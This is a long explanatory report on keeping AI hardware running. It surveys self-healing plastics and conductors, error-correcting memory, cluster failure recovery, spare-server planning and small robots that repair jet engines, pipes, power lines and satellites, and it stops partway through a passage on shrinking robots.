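Plastics that heal at room temperature without help either use up a stored liquid or are soft. Molecules have to move for a crack to close, and in a stiff material at its working temperature they barely do. Stiff plastics that heal many times therefore need heat, along with a system that can detect when to apply it. A part whose Diels–Alder or vitrimer bonds open at 120 °C loses its shape not far above that temperature, so it cannot be used close to hot power electronics.

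The stored liquids also spoil. Pang and Bond left sets of their panels for different periods before denting them. Fresh panels kept 93% of their bending strength. Three-week-old panels kept 75%, no better than panels without a healing agent, and nine-week-old panels kept 55%. Better chemistry should make the liquids last longer, and sealed capsules may well outlast these filled fibres. But servers stay in service for years and buildings for decades, and a healing agent that spoils before a crack forms only weakens the material.

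Healing features can weaken a part even before it is damaged. In one glass-fibre laminate that Blaiszik and colleagues describe, layers of hollow fibres reduced bending strength by 16%. In carbon fibre, the loss was 8% when the hollow fibres were spread among the solid ones and 2% when they were spaced further apart, but the wider spacing made the laminate heal less well. Capsules make plain epoxy tougher because a crack has to go around them, but they made a woven carbon-fibre laminate less tough by forcing its layers apart.

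Finally, most mechanisms join surfaces but do not replace lost material. If a blade loses a chip of plastic or a seal wears thin, the remaining surface has nothing to bond to. The gel-filled hole is the exception, but it needs pumps, two tanks and a level surface. In 2010, Blaiszik and colleagues knew of no system that mended broken fibres, and the North Carolina laminate does not mend them either.

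### Which parts of a data centre or robot could benefit

Coatings are the easiest place to start because a scratch is thin and a healed coating carries no load. Paint containing capsules of linseed oil kept scratched steel free of visible rust through 72 hours of salt spray. A silicone-based version cut the electrical current leaking through a scratch more than tenfold, which indicates the scratch had sealed. Coolant pipes, outdoor chillers, generator housings and steel frames could use such coatings. Nissan introduced a car finish in 2005 that flows back into fine scratches, and a company spun out of the Illinois group has sold capsule additives for anti-corrosion paint.

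Seals and hoses also look promising, because stopping a leak is easier than restoring strength. Since the Second World War, military aircraft have used fuel tanks lined with rubber that swells into bullet holes. A sheet of EMAA, the plastic in the North Carolina laminate, closes a bullet hole by itself because friction from the bullet melts the edges, which then spring back. Sheets about 1 mm thick sometimes held over 3 megapascals (about 30 atmospheres) afterwards. Beiermann and colleagues made a flexible bladder with capsules in its middle layer and pierced it with needles up to 2.4 mm across. After 24 hours, some of the punctures held about one atmosphere, which is somewhat low for a pumped coolant loop. None of these tests reproduced the condition that matters in a data centre, warm coolant flowing past the seal for years.

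The laminate that mends when heated would suit large fan blades, including the glass-fibre ones in many cooling towers, as well as wind-turbine blades and the arms and panels of robots. A robot could heat its own arm while parked overnight. Concrete with bacteria or added minerals would suit foundations, floor slabs and water tanks. Basilisk, a Delft spin-off, sells a bacterial additive. For aircraft, an expert quoted by Flight Safety Australia expects such materials to lengthen the time between repairs, with adoption depending on weight, complexity, maintenance rules and regulators' approval. Server racks raise fewer of those problems than wings do, but their owners have less reason to pay for self-healing materials because leaving a cracked panel unrepaired costs little.

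These materials address very few of the faults that stop AI hardware today. Meta's training logs list GPUs, memory, network links, drives and software bugs, and cracked casings and crumbling foundations are not among the larger causes. A plastic that healed perfectly would therefore barely change the 3% to 13% yearly fault rate of a GPU. Structural materials fail more slowly, as pipes corrode, hoses perish and concrete leaks. These failures would become a serious problem only if the electronics lasted a decade or more, or if machines kept replacing them for that long.

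## Electronics that heal or work round damage

The electronics in a data centre fail long before the pipes and walls do, so healing them would help more. Researchers have built conductors that reconnect after a cut, and heat can undo part of the ageing in transistors and flash memory. Nobody has yet made a processor that mends a broken wire inside itself. AI chips and clusters depend on fault tolerance instead.

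### Conductors that reconnect themselves

The Illinois group that made the first self-healing epoxy later filled its capsules with metal to repair circuits. *Self-healing technology developed for circuit repair* (Bogue, 2012) describes the test device, which had gold lines on glass under a layer of epoxy. The capsules held a gallium-indium alloy that melts at about 16 °C and is therefore liquid at room temperature. The researchers bent the device until a crack ran through the epoxy and cut a gold line. The crack tore open the capsules in its path, and the liquid metal filled the gap. Current returned after 160 microseconds on average, and the line regained more than 99% of its original conductivity. The alloy conducts only about a twelfth as well as gold, but the bridge was so short that it barely reduced the line's conductivity.

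Where the capsules were placed mattered more than how many there were. Capsules about 200 micrometres long, mixed into the epoxy, healed 90% of the samples when they filled 16% of its volume, the most the group tried. Capsules of about 10 micrometres, placed directly on the gold, healed every sample while filling only 0.7%. *Self-Healing Electronics Could Work Longer, Reduce Waste* (Ahlberg, 2013) gives 90% for a small amount of capsules, which seems to mix the two results. An earlier account, *Autonomic Restoration of Conductivity in Li-ion Batteries and Highly Conductive Microelectronic Circuits* (Blaiszik, Kramer and colleagues, 2011), reports that circuits with plain epoxy, epoxy with glass beads or epoxy with solid gallium beads all stayed broken, so the released liquid must have restored the circuit. As with the epoxy, each capsule works once.

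A rubbery material from Carnegie Mellon University avoids even the brief interruption. Markvicka, Bartlett and Majidi (2018) stirred droplets of gallium–indium alloy, about 50 micrometres across, into silicone until they made up half its volume. The mixture doesn't conduct at first, because rubber separates the droplets and each has an insulating skin of oxide. Pressing a stylus along a line bursts the droplets there, and they run together into a conducting trace half a millimetre wide. A blade or hole punch also bursts the droplets along the edge of the cut, and they join into a new path around the damage.

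The current never stopped during these tests. A series of razor cuts added less than 1 ohm to a trace's resistance, and punched holes slightly reduced it because the current had a path on each side of the hole. The researchers also wired a soft walking robot with the material, and it walked as before after they punched out more than half the width of one power trace. The rubber stays cut, though, and Carmel Majidi told Physics World's *Self-healing composite could make resilient robot skin* that the material repairs itself electrically but not mechanically. *Self-healing liquid metal composite for reconfigurable and recyclable soft electronics* (2021) describes a later composite that can also be rewired and recycled. *Ultrasensitive and ultrastretchable electrically self-healing conductors* (Li, 2025) demonstrates a stretchable conductor in an LED display and an electronic patch.

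None of these materials is close to replacing the wiring in a server. The Carnegie Mellon traces conduct less than 1/400 as well as copper. Markvicka and colleagues estimate that 5 amps warmed a 45 mm trace by 44 °C, while an H100 GPU draws several hundred amps. Neighbouring traces also had to be 2.5 mm apart, centre to centre, or pressing one could short it to the next. The material suits sensors and low-power wiring that has to bend, such as in a robot's arm. Capsules could suit long cable runs. Nancy Sottos of the Illinois group mentions the miles of wire in an aircraft, where finding the break can be harder than fixing it.

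### Heat and rest for ageing transistors

Some ageing inside a chip is reversible because the material is still in place. In bias temperature instability, for example, some of the trapped charge escapes when the voltage is removed, part of it in less than a second and part over hours or days. Some of the damage is permanent at ordinary temperatures.

Heat and a small reverse voltage speed up this recovery. In 2014 Xinfei Guo, Wayne Burleson and Mircea Stan aged programmable chips in an oven and then treated them this way. They reported that the chips returned to within 90% of their original timing margin in a quarter of the time they had spent under stress. If a working GPU needed the same ratio, it would spend a fifth of its life recovering. Operators could hide some of this downtime by resting chips in turn, but they would have to buy a quarter more chips to do the same work. Hot-carrier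 damage is harder to reverse and generally needs temperatures of several hundred degrees.

Flash memory, which stores data in solid-state drives, wears out in a similar way. Writing and erasing a cell forces electrons through a thin insulator, leaving defects that build up until the cell can no longer hold its charge reliably. Baking the memory removes many of the defects, but an oven hot enough to do this quickly would destroy the rest of the drive. In 2012 engineers at the Taiwanese company Macronix built tiny heaters into the memory. The heaters took the cells to about 800 °C for a few milliseconds, and the cells survived more than 100 million cycles, compared with roughly 10,000 for ordinary flash of the time. Ordinary drives still don't have such heaters. Instead, they spread writes evenly over the cells and replace worn blocks with spares.

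### Why a broken wire in a processor stays broken

The first obstacle is size. The narrowest copper wires in a current AI processor are roughly 15 nanometres wide, and the smallest Illinois capsules were about 700 times wider. In smaller capsules, the oxide skin on the metal, which doesn't conduct, would take up a larger share of each droplet. Markvicka and colleagues put the skin's thickness at 0.5 to 3 nanometres. At 3 nanometres, a droplet 15 nanometres across would be nearly 80% oxide by volume.

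The wires are also out of reach. A modern processor has a dozen or more layers of wiring embedded in a hard insulator, and the finished chip sits under a metal lid or cooling plate. "In a multilayer integrated circuit, there's no opening it up," Sottos says in Ahlberg's account, so the usual repair is a new chip. The factory would have to add a healing agent while building the layers, but it heats wafers to around 400 °C at that stage, and the capsules' plastic shells would not survive. A repair machine could not use the factory's methods to add new copper later, because the heat would melt the solder in the package, which has a melting point of about 220 °C.

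Gallium leaking from a capsule could also contaminate the chip. The silicon in a wafer is at least 99.9999999% pure, and chip makers change how it conducts by adding tiny, measured amounts of other elements. Gallium is one of these elements, so a leak could alter nearby transistors. It also forms alloys with the copper and aluminium in the wiring. Electromigration, the most common kind of wire failure, wouldn't open a capsule anyway, because it creates a void without a sudden crack.

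Engineers can rewire a chip from outside with a focused ion beam, which cuts through the layers and deposits metal to join two wires. They use it to test design changes on prototypes. The process needs a vacuum chamber, an exact map of the circuit and often hours of skilled work for each chip, and it is too coarse for many of the finest wires. Replacing a GPU that has failed in service is far cheaper than repairing it this way.

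### Error correction and spare memory

Computers handle most memory faults by storing extra bits that reveal which bit is wrong. Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published the standard method in 1950. Suppose the data are the four bits 1011. Hamming's code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and fills positions 1, 2 and 4 with check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones even in a particular group of positions:

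- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The stored word is then 0110011. Suppose position 6 flips from 1 to 0 while the word is in memory.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Read back | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |

When the memory controller reads the word, check 1 still finds an even number of ones, but checks 2 and 4 find odd numbers. Adding the labels of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the wrong bit. The controller flips that bit back, so the program receives the correct value.

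This code can't correct two wrong bits. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, and the controller would wrongly flip position 1, adding a third error. An eighth bit prevents this by making the number of ones in the whole word even. One flip makes that total odd, but two leave it even, so an even total with a failed check means that two bits are wrong. The controller can't tell which ones, but it can detect that the word is unreliable. Engineers call this SECDED, for single error correction, double error detection. Longer words need proportionally fewer extra bits, and eight are enough for 64 bits of data.

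According to Cui and colleagues, NVIDIA's GPUs protect their memory and caches with SECDED codes, which correct one wrong bit and detect two. Single-bit corrections are so routine that they do not appear in the logs the team studied. A double-bit error triggers containment, page offlining and row remapping, which replaces the faulty row of memory cells with a spare. Each memory bank has only a few spare rows. When they run out, the GPU logs a remapping failure, and the Delta supercomputer's engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly log these failures. Monitoring also matters, because a GPU can fail to contain a memory error. In one such case on Delta, no alarm prompted anyone to reset the GPU, and the error persisted for 17 days.

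The rest of the GPU is less well protected than its memory. Data on NVLink, the connection between GPUs, carries a checksum, and the link resends damaged data. About a third of the jobs that hit an NVLink error still finished. But the GPU system processor, a small helper chip that takes over management tasks from the server's main processor, had no comparable safeguard. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU unusable until the server was rebooted, and one recovery took 23 hours. In the first version of the Delta study, errors in the rest of the GPU were over 30 times as frequent as uncorrectable memory errors. This ratio doesn't hold everywhere, since HBM memory was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's newer job.

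### Spare cores and reprogrammable circuits

Spare processing cores mostly compensate for manufacturing faults. NVIDIA's H100 design contains 144 blocks of cores, but the version in most AI servers has 132 switched on. If dust or a flaw ruins one block, the maker turns it off and still sells the chip, because throwing away every H100 with a single bad block would make the good ones much more expensive. The spares are less useful once the chip is in service. The maker permanently sets which blocks are on, and operators have no published way to turn on an unused block when a working one fails.

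Cerebras, an American chip company, takes this approach much further by making one processor from almost an entire silicon wafer. A piece of silicon that large always has defects. Its third-generation chip has about 900,000 working cores, each about 0.05 square millimetres, so a defect that ruins one core wastes around a hundredth of the area it would waste in an H100 block. The wafer also has spare cores and links. Once testing has found the bad cores, the links can be set to bypass them, so software can treat the working cores as an unbroken grid. In principle, the links could also be reset to bypass a core that failed in service, as long as spare cores remained nearby.

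Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are more flexible still. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits depend on a stored configuration, so loading a new file changes them. Radiation can flip bits in this configuration, so spacecraft regularly compare it with a protected copy and rewrite any wrong bits. If a block of the chip is permanently damaged, engineers can load a design that doesn't use that block. But Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose found in 2007 that ordinary logic took about 35 times as much silicon and about 14 times as much power on an FPGA as on a custom chip. Those numbers have probably changed since, but a large gap remains, and big AI models run mostly on chips with fixed circuits.

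### An amplifier that retuned itself

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology built a chip that could find new settings for itself after losing part of its circuitry. *Integrated Self-Healing for mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* (Bowers, Sengupta and colleagues, 2013) describes the chip, a 28-gigahertz radio amplifier with sensors for power, current and temperature. A small digital controller on the chip could change the voltages on the transistors and the effective length of the lines that combine their output. These settings had 262,144 possible combinations. The controller took about 3 microseconds to set one and read the sensors, so it could try them all in at most 0.8 seconds.

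The team then cut away one of the amplifier's two output stages with a laser. At low signal levels, output power fell by 7.2 decibels without retuning, to about 19% of its original level, and by 3.3 decibels with retuning, to about 47%. The missing stage had supplied half of the power, so the controller recovered nearly all that the other stage could deliver. It adjusted the lines without repairing the destroyed transistors. The designers had matched the lines to two working stages, so without retuning the lines wasted power when only one stage remained.

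Retuning also corrected manufacturing differences. With default settings, none of the tested chips met all of the team's targets for power, gain, efficiency and tolerance of a mismatched antenna, but 80% did after retuning. The researchers chose the targets to demonstrate the improvement, so the increase is weak evidence about ordinary factory yields. The sensors used less than 6% as much power as the amplifier.

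This works well for an amplifier because its output can vary in strength, and the controller can search for the setting that gives the most power. A processor with a broken wire in its adding circuit, however, gives wrong sums at every setting. Digital chips can still use a similar loop to compensate for ageing. Sensors measure how quickly signals cross the chip, and when ageing slows them, a controller raises the voltage or lowers the clock speed, but raising the voltage makes the transistors age faster.

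### Automatic recovery in a cluster

Once a fault gets past these defences, the software running the cluster has to deal with it. Most large training jobs stop when one GPU fails, because every GPU needs results from the others at each step. *FailBench* (2026) compares seven ways of dividing up the work and finds six configurations that halted completely after one crash. Arrangements in which GPUs don't wait for each other at every step kept running. In one of them, the remaining GPUs processed data faster after the crash, though the model didn't learn any more efficiently.

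Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance automates the recovery of its training jobs. Monitoring software checks the network every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 seconds and the operating system every 2 seconds. Without these checks, many faults would go unnoticed until the job timed out about ten minutes later. If the evidence clearly points to one machine, such as a missing GPU, the software immediately stops the job and removes that machine. It doesn't remove a machine at the first network fault, because a link that cuts in and out may recover.

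When the cause is unclear, the software pauses the job and tests the GPUs, then the connections inside each machine, then the connections between neighbours. If everything passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, the software removes recent changes to the training code. As a last resort, it reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, for example, it first makes six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the fault appears in the group 12 to 15. It then makes six new groups, each containing the machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the fault appears in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. Two rounds are enough to find a single machine that computes wrong results without any alarm, and only about 1% of failures in ByteDance's largest jobs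 needed this method.

Speed matters more than precision here because thousands of GPUs sit idle during a diagnosis. When a job hangs, ByteDance's software compares what each machine was doing and removes the whole group that was behaving differently, often eight machines when only one or two are faulty. In one case it removed six machines immediately, and background tests took several days to find the two with defective cores. These decisions also rest on imperfect tests, since NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of the GPUs that silently corrupt data in ByteDance's clusters.

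Meta has a similar tool that finds the server holding up a job. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time, in under five seconds per analysis. The tests used jobs of hundreds of GPUs and faults the engineers had chosen, so unfamiliar faults in a larger job may be harder to trace.

After removing a machine, the software brings in a standby that has already passed its own tests and loads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Any work since the checkpoint is lost, so frequent checkpoints are better if saving them barely slows training. ByteDance's system saves one after every training step. It keeps one copy in the machine's own memory and another in the memory of a machine from a different group, so a copy survives if the software removes the first machine's whole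 group. This slows training by less than 1%. When the engineers saved equally often with the ordinary method, which stops training while the data are written, speed fell to about 40%.

With these measures in place, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. Automatically removing a machine and restarting resolved 128 of that job's 175 incidents, and 71 of 125 in a second job that lasted a month. Most of the remaining incidents involved changes to the training code. Performance slipped late in both jobs. Wan and colleagues attribute this to new code and to the length of the runs, which they say made the cluster more prone to failures. This is slight evidence of wear within months, but they give no figures that separate it from the effects of bugs.

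At larger scales, restarting after a failure becomes the problem. Salpekar and colleagues report restarts of up to 10 minutes on about 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 44% of the time for training. Standby machines don't solve this because all the other machines still have to reconnect, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

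Meta divides the cluster into several groups of thousands of GPUs. Each group trains a full copy of the model on different data, so if a GPU fails, only its group stops. That group then fetches the current model from the others. During the step in which it catches up, it contributes zeros to the combined update, so every copy ends the step with the same numbers. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. The engineers measured the stall on 98,000 GPUs, but tested the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 and extrapolated.

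Having several groups do the same calculation would avoid most stalls, because any one group could fail without anything being lost. *SPARe* (2026), which proposes a scheme that needs less computation, notes that keeping three copies of the work triples the computation. Few operators would pay for three times as many GPUs to save a few minutes per failure.

Commercial products now offer much of the same recovery. NVIDIA's *Which GPU systems detect a failing accelerator and resume the job* (2026) advertises Mission Control, which detects faulty GPUs, isolates their servers and restarts jobs without an engineer stepping in. It also promises "automated hardware remediation", but gives no success rates. Software can reset a GPU or reboot a server, but it can't replace a dead GPU.

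### How long the spares last

ByteDance keeps very few standby machines. Its engineers estimate each machine's chance of failing on a given day, treat the failures as independent, and keep enough standbys to replace every failed machine on 99 days out of 100. That comes to two standbys for a job on 128 or 256 machines, three for 512 and four for 1,024. These numbers fit a rate of about 1.2 failures a day among 1,024 machines. Each machine has 16 GPUs, so if every failure is a GPU failure, the rate is nearly 3% per GPU per year, at the low end of the range in other clusters.

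Such a small pool works only because ByteDance keeps refilling it. If removed machines were never returned to it, the fifth failure would happen after about four days and leave the job one machine short. Many removed machines need only a reset or a test, so a fairer calculation counts only those that need a new part.

Suppose a job needs N servers, each server permanently fails at a rate of r per year, and S spares wait unused without ageing. A spare replaces each server that fails, so the job always has N servers running and loses N × r of them a year. It runs short at failure number S + 1, which on average comes after:

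time = (S + 1) / (N × r)

If a job runs on 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and one failed GPU puts a server out of use, the server failure rate r is eight times the rate for a GPU. Between 1% and 9% of GPUs probably need replacing each year, so the job would lose between 80 and 720 servers a year.

| Spare servers | Time until the job runs short, if 1% of GPUs need replacing each year | The same, if 9% do |
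|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 weeks | 6 days |
| 50 | 8 months | 4 weeks |
| 200 | 2.5 years | 15 weeks |
| 1,000 | 12.5 years | 17 months |

Two hundred spares last about four times as long as 50. The first version of the Delta study recommends 5 to 20% extra capacity, equivalent to 50 to 200 spares here, and puts the cost for its example system at over a million dollars a month. But that recommendation is for a system in which failed servers return to work after repair. Without repairs, the extra capacity runs out in between four weeks and two and a half years.

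The table leaves out failed drives, power supplies and network parts, and is based on the assumption that GPUs fail no more often as they age. This makes it too optimistic, and the 12.5-year figure is especially doubtful. But the table is too pessimistic in counting a server with seven working GPUs as a total loss. Software could give that server smaller jobs, or run the main job on fewer servers. A technician or robot on site could also build one working server from the parts of two broken ones.

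## Small robots that repair places people cannot reach

A technician can build one working server from two broken ones because the parts are easy to reach. Small repair robots have mostly come from industries where reaching a fault costs more than fixing it, such as aviation, gas supply and satellites. Most of these robots only inspect. Many of those that make repairs have done so only in demonstrations, and nearly all of them need a person to decide what to do.

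### Particles that swim to a scratch

The smallest repair machines are metal particles in a liquid. In 2015 Jinxing Li, Joseph Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, used them to mend a scratched circuit, working with Anna Balazs's group at the University of Pittsburgh. Each particle was a gold sphere with platinum over one half. The particles were fueled by hydrogen peroxide in the liquid, so they didn't have to carry any fuel.

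Platinum makes hydrogen peroxide break down into water and oxygen. Chemistry World's *Janus particles swim to site of damaged electrical circuit* attributes the motion to the escaping oxygen, which pushes the particle along like a jet. *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots* describes a different mechanism for rods that, like these particles, are made of platinum and gold. A reaction at the platinum end releases protons and electrons. The electrons travel through the metal and the protons through the liquid to the gold end, where a second reaction uses up both. The uneven spread of charge creates an electric field that drives the rod forward, platinum end first. This mechanism may well help move the spherical particles too.

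The particles have no sensors and nobody steers them. Water molecules knock them about, so a sphere one micrometre across loses its heading in roughly a second. The particles therefore wander over the surface until some fall into the scratch, where a coating on the gold side helps them stick. In the test, the scratch had cut a circuit connected to an LED. Electronics Online's *Self-healing electronics made possible by immune-inspired nanomotors* reports that particles lodged in the scratch and bridged the gap, and the LED lit up again. These particles stay in place as the repair material, but someone would have to rinse off the rest.

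The method would not work on a packaged chip. The test circuit lay exposed under a liquid, while a processor's wires are sealed inside the chip. Hydrogen peroxide also corrodes copper. Even if the particles could get in, one 100 nanometres across would touch about three neighbouring wires in the finest layer and short them. Li suggested that the method would be better used on the conductive layer of a solar cell, which scratches easily and is hard to repair.

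Newer particles fix some of these problems. *Advances in Architectural Design, Propulsion Mechanisms, and Applications of Asymmetric Nanomotors*, a review of such particles, notes that most are rigid, conduct poorly and can't be soldered at low temperatures. It describes a version that another group made from Galinstan, a liquid metal similar to the one in the self-healing circuits, with platinum as the catalyst. Unlike a hard sphere, a soft droplet can change shape to fit a gap. *A Light-Powered Micropump with Dynamic Collective Behavior for Reparation* states that hydrogen peroxide and the usual alternative fuels are toxic, so some researchers drive their particles with light, ultrasound, or magnetic or electric fields. The particles still need a liquid to move through, and the lamp or magnet that drives them is far larger than they are.

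### Robots inside jet engines

Jet engines have inspection ports, narrow holes through which a technician can push a borescope, a camera on a thin probe. If a stone or other debris dents a compressor blade, stress concentrates at the dent and can start a crack. To prevent this, a specialist grinds the dent into a smooth, shallow curve, a repair called boreblending. The specialist can do this through the port with long, slender tools while the engine stays on the wing, but must first travel to the aircraft.

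*Teleoperated In-Situ Repair of an Aeroengine*, by Alatorre, Nasser and colleagues at Rolls-Royce and the University of Nottingham, describes a robot that lets the specialist work remotely. The team built it around a tube 8.5 mm wide that fits through the port. Motors on a frame outside the engine pull steel cables to bend the tube's tip. The tip carries a diamond grinding tool, which compressed air spins at more than 250,000 revolutions a minute. A stereo camera in the tube measures the damage in three dimensions. A separate motor turns the engine's shaft until the damaged blade is beside the port, so the robot doesn't have to crawl from blade to blade.

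The specialist can't steer the tool directly, because the picture arrives too late. A signal took 74 milliseconds to travel from a computer on British fibre broadband to another on a British 3G connection and back, and the software's repeated exchanges stretched the delay between an action and its visible result to almost a second. The team therefore split the work. The specialist looks at a 3D image of the blade, marks the two points where the dent meets the edge and the point where it is deepest, and chooses the shape of the cut. A computer beside the engine turns this into a path of steps a hundredth of a millimetre long and runs the motors. If the connection drops, the computer withdraws the tool to a safe position and waits.

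In tests the robot ground 11 blades, with a median error of 0.064 mm between the intended and measured shapes, about the width of a hair. The team also demonstrated it on a production engine. This is a real repair, but a person recognised the damage and decided how much metal to remove, and a crew at the aircraft had to attach and remove the robot. Alatorre and colleagues expect response time to fall from several days to a few hours, mainly because the specialist would no longer have to travel.

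Some parts of an engine are too far from a port for a straight tube to reach, so the Nottingham group built snake-like arms that bend along their whole length. According to the University of Nottingham's *Robotics for In-situ Repair*, an arm can be more than 40 times as long as it is wide. In *Development of a slender continuum robotic system for on-wing inspection/repair*, the arm followed a curved path one metre long to within 10 mm and placed its tool within 1 mm of a target at the end. That is accurate enough for inspection, but the error is about 15 times the grinding robot's. *Design of a continuum robot for in-situ repair of aero engine*, a doctoral thesis, describes a 1,266 mm arm that followed a preplanned path to the first compressor stage of a Rolls-Royce engine.

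A snake arm can also deliver material. The hot parts of an engine have a ceramic coating that flakes off with use, and *Design, Modelling and Validation of a Novel Extra Slender Continuum Robot* (2019) proposes patching it with a miniature flame-spray gun. The arm has 13 sections and a central channel that carries fuel gas and coating powder to the gun, which melts the powder and sprays it onto the bare patch. Because the supplies come from outside, the size of the arm doesn't limit how much coating it can apply.

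It is unclear how often any of these machines repairs an engine in normal service. The grinding robot was demonstrated on a Trent XWB engine in January 2018. Later that year Rolls-Royce's James Kell said in Australian Aviation's *Rolls-Royce unveils robot prototypes for engine maintenance* that such robots would "begin to be introduced over the next few years". The Engineer gave the snake arm a manufacturing prize in 2022, but public accounts give no count of repaired engines. Rolls-Royce also proposed swarms of crawling robots about 10 mm across, which a snake arm would drop into the engine. World of Aviation says they would inspect the engine visually, and Kell said they were still a long way from everyday use.

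Automated inspection has advanced further. RTX (2026), the parent company of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, says airlines and repair shops already use its software to find damage in borescope video. At GE Aerospace, two robotic arms scan turbine disks removed from the engine. An inspector can start the scan and do something else, but Tomorrow's World Today's *GE Aerospace Teaches Robots the Ins and Outs of Repairing Jet Engines* quotes the company's Sam Blazek saying a person still has to look at the screen "and make the call".

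### Pipes, turbine blades and power lines

Pipes suit small robots, and many machines can already travel through them. *Soft Robot Navigates Complex Branching Pipelines* (Nandi, 2026) describes a soft-bodied robot that senses its own shape, which helps it get through bends and junctions. The robot inspects pipes but doesn't repair them.

Robots routinely help repair some larger pipes. Contractors often renew an old sewer by lining it with a resin-soaked sleeve that hardens in place. The sleeve covers the openings where house drains join, so a tethered robot cuts them open again while an operator in a van controls the cutter by camera. In the United States, the company ULC built a robot called CISBOT for cast-iron gas mains, whose joints leak as their packing dries out. A crew digs one hole and puts the robot into the pipe while gas is still flowing. It crawls from joint to joint, drills into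 each and injects sealant. Power and sealant reach it through a cable and hose, which also let the crew pull it back if it breaks down. Gas companies have paid for this work for years, mainly because it avoids digging up the street at every joint.

Wind turbine blades usually need repair because of erosion. The tip of a large blade moves at about 300 km/h, fast enough for rain to wear away the front edge. Aerones of Latvia and Rope Robotics of Denmark sell robotic repair as a service. Technicians hang a robot from ropes, and it moves along the blade, sands the worn edge and spreads filler or a protective coating. They control it remotely and check the result on camera. They don't have to hang from the ropes themselves, but they still have to drive to the turbine and rig the robot. BladeBUG, a British company, has tried a robot that needs less rigging, with six legs and suction cups for feet.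 It walked 50 metres along a blade in a 2020 test.

Hydro-Québec, the Canadian electricity company, developed LineScout to work on high-voltage lines while they carry current. The battery-powered robot rolls along the cable on wheels. When it meets an obstacle, such as a clamp, it grips the cable on both sides of the obstacle and moves its wheels past. Operators on the ground look for damage through its cameras. The robot can tighten a loose bolt or fit a clamp over broken strands to hold the cable together until a crew can make a permanent repair. A crew also has to put the robot on the line and take it off.

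### Satellites, where no technician can come

Someone can fetch a robot that gets stuck on a power line, but no astronaut has ever visited geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator. When a satellite fails there, its owner normally abandons it.

Many of these satellites still work when they retire. New Atlas reports that Intelsat 901's only problem after 15 years was that it had run out of the propellant it needed to hold its position. In February 2020, Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicle 1 docked with the satellite and took over the steering with its own engines. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop Grumman launches robotic spacecraft for satellite servicing missions* says the company's two craft of this type have docked with three satellites and together provided more than 10 years of extra service.

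These missions are commercial services, but they don't repair the satellite. Its tank stays empty, and it can no longer hold its position if the visiting craft leaves. Each craft can serve only one satellite at a time. Space Connect reports that one such craft supported Optus D3, an Australian communications satellite, from May 2025. Via Satellite's *Optus Completes First Part of Project Aurora* (2026) reports that the craft undocked in August 2026 and that the satellite is due to get a permanent propulsion pod in late 2027.

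A robot with two arms is on its way to fit that pod. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches novel geosynchronous robotic servicing satellite on decade-long mission* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman's Mission Robotic Vehicle launched on 21 July 2026. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed the arms with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Three propulsion pods, each the size of a washing machine, are travelling separately. The robot is to catch them one at a time and attach them to satellites. Few satellites have fittings for a visiting robot, so the arms will grip the ring or bolt holes that once held the satellite to its rocket. DARPA's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Lifts Off* (2026) says a pod should add six years or more to a satellite's life.

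The robot has not serviced anything yet. Dunn (2026), in *Northrop Grumman launches private robot mission to strap jetpacks on aging satellites*, expects it to be in position by mid-2027. Fitting pods is closer to adding a part than to repair, though DARPA also plans to demonstrate mechanical repairs and upgrades. Naval researchers started working on the idea more than 20 years ago. The first contractor, Maxar, left in 2019, and the planned 2024 launch slipped by two years (Breaking Defense, 2026).

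People will still do part of the work, but *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Launches into Orbit* (Winget, 2026) says software on the spacecraft will control operations close to another satellite, where a late command could cause a collision. Northrop Grumman's subsidiary SpaceLogistics will operate the craft, and NASA is contributing its experience of crewed and uncrewed missions. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel to geosynchronous orbit and back, and ground networks add to the delay, so anyone steering the arms from Earth would face much the same problem as the engine specialist.

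A second servicing mission in 2026 failed. NASA paid Katalyst Space, an Arizona company, $30 million to raise the orbit of the Swift telescope, which was sinking towards the atmosphere. Katalyst designed, built and launched a three-armed craft called LINK in less than a year. *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory* reports that LINK started spinning out of control about three weeks after its launch on 3 July. The company later fired the craft's engines and deployed its arms, but LINK got no closer than about 12 km to the telescope. According to NASA, LINK also kept losing contact with the ground, and it fell back into the atmosphere on 25 September. The mission had only one repair robot, so nothing could mend or replace it when it broke.

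Robots have already swapped parts in orbit between satellites designed for it. In DARPA's 2007 Orbital Express test, an arm on one satellite transferred a battery and a flight computer to and from another. Engineers had put the parts in boxes with standard latches and connectors, so the arm didn't have to undo screws or cut through insulation. The same approach would matter for AI computers in orbit, and it makes a robot's work easier on the ground too.

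### What a robot loses as it shrinks

In most of the repair robots described here, only the end that reaches the damage is small. The engine robot's motors and air supply stay outside, and a hose feeds the gas-pipe robot. Physical limits make it hard to build such robots any other way.

The pull of a muscle, cable or piston depends on its cross-section, so force falls with the square of the robot's length. Slender parts also buckle. Alatorre and colleagues calculate the load that would buckle the bending rods in their robot with Euler's formula:

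P = π²EI / (KL)²

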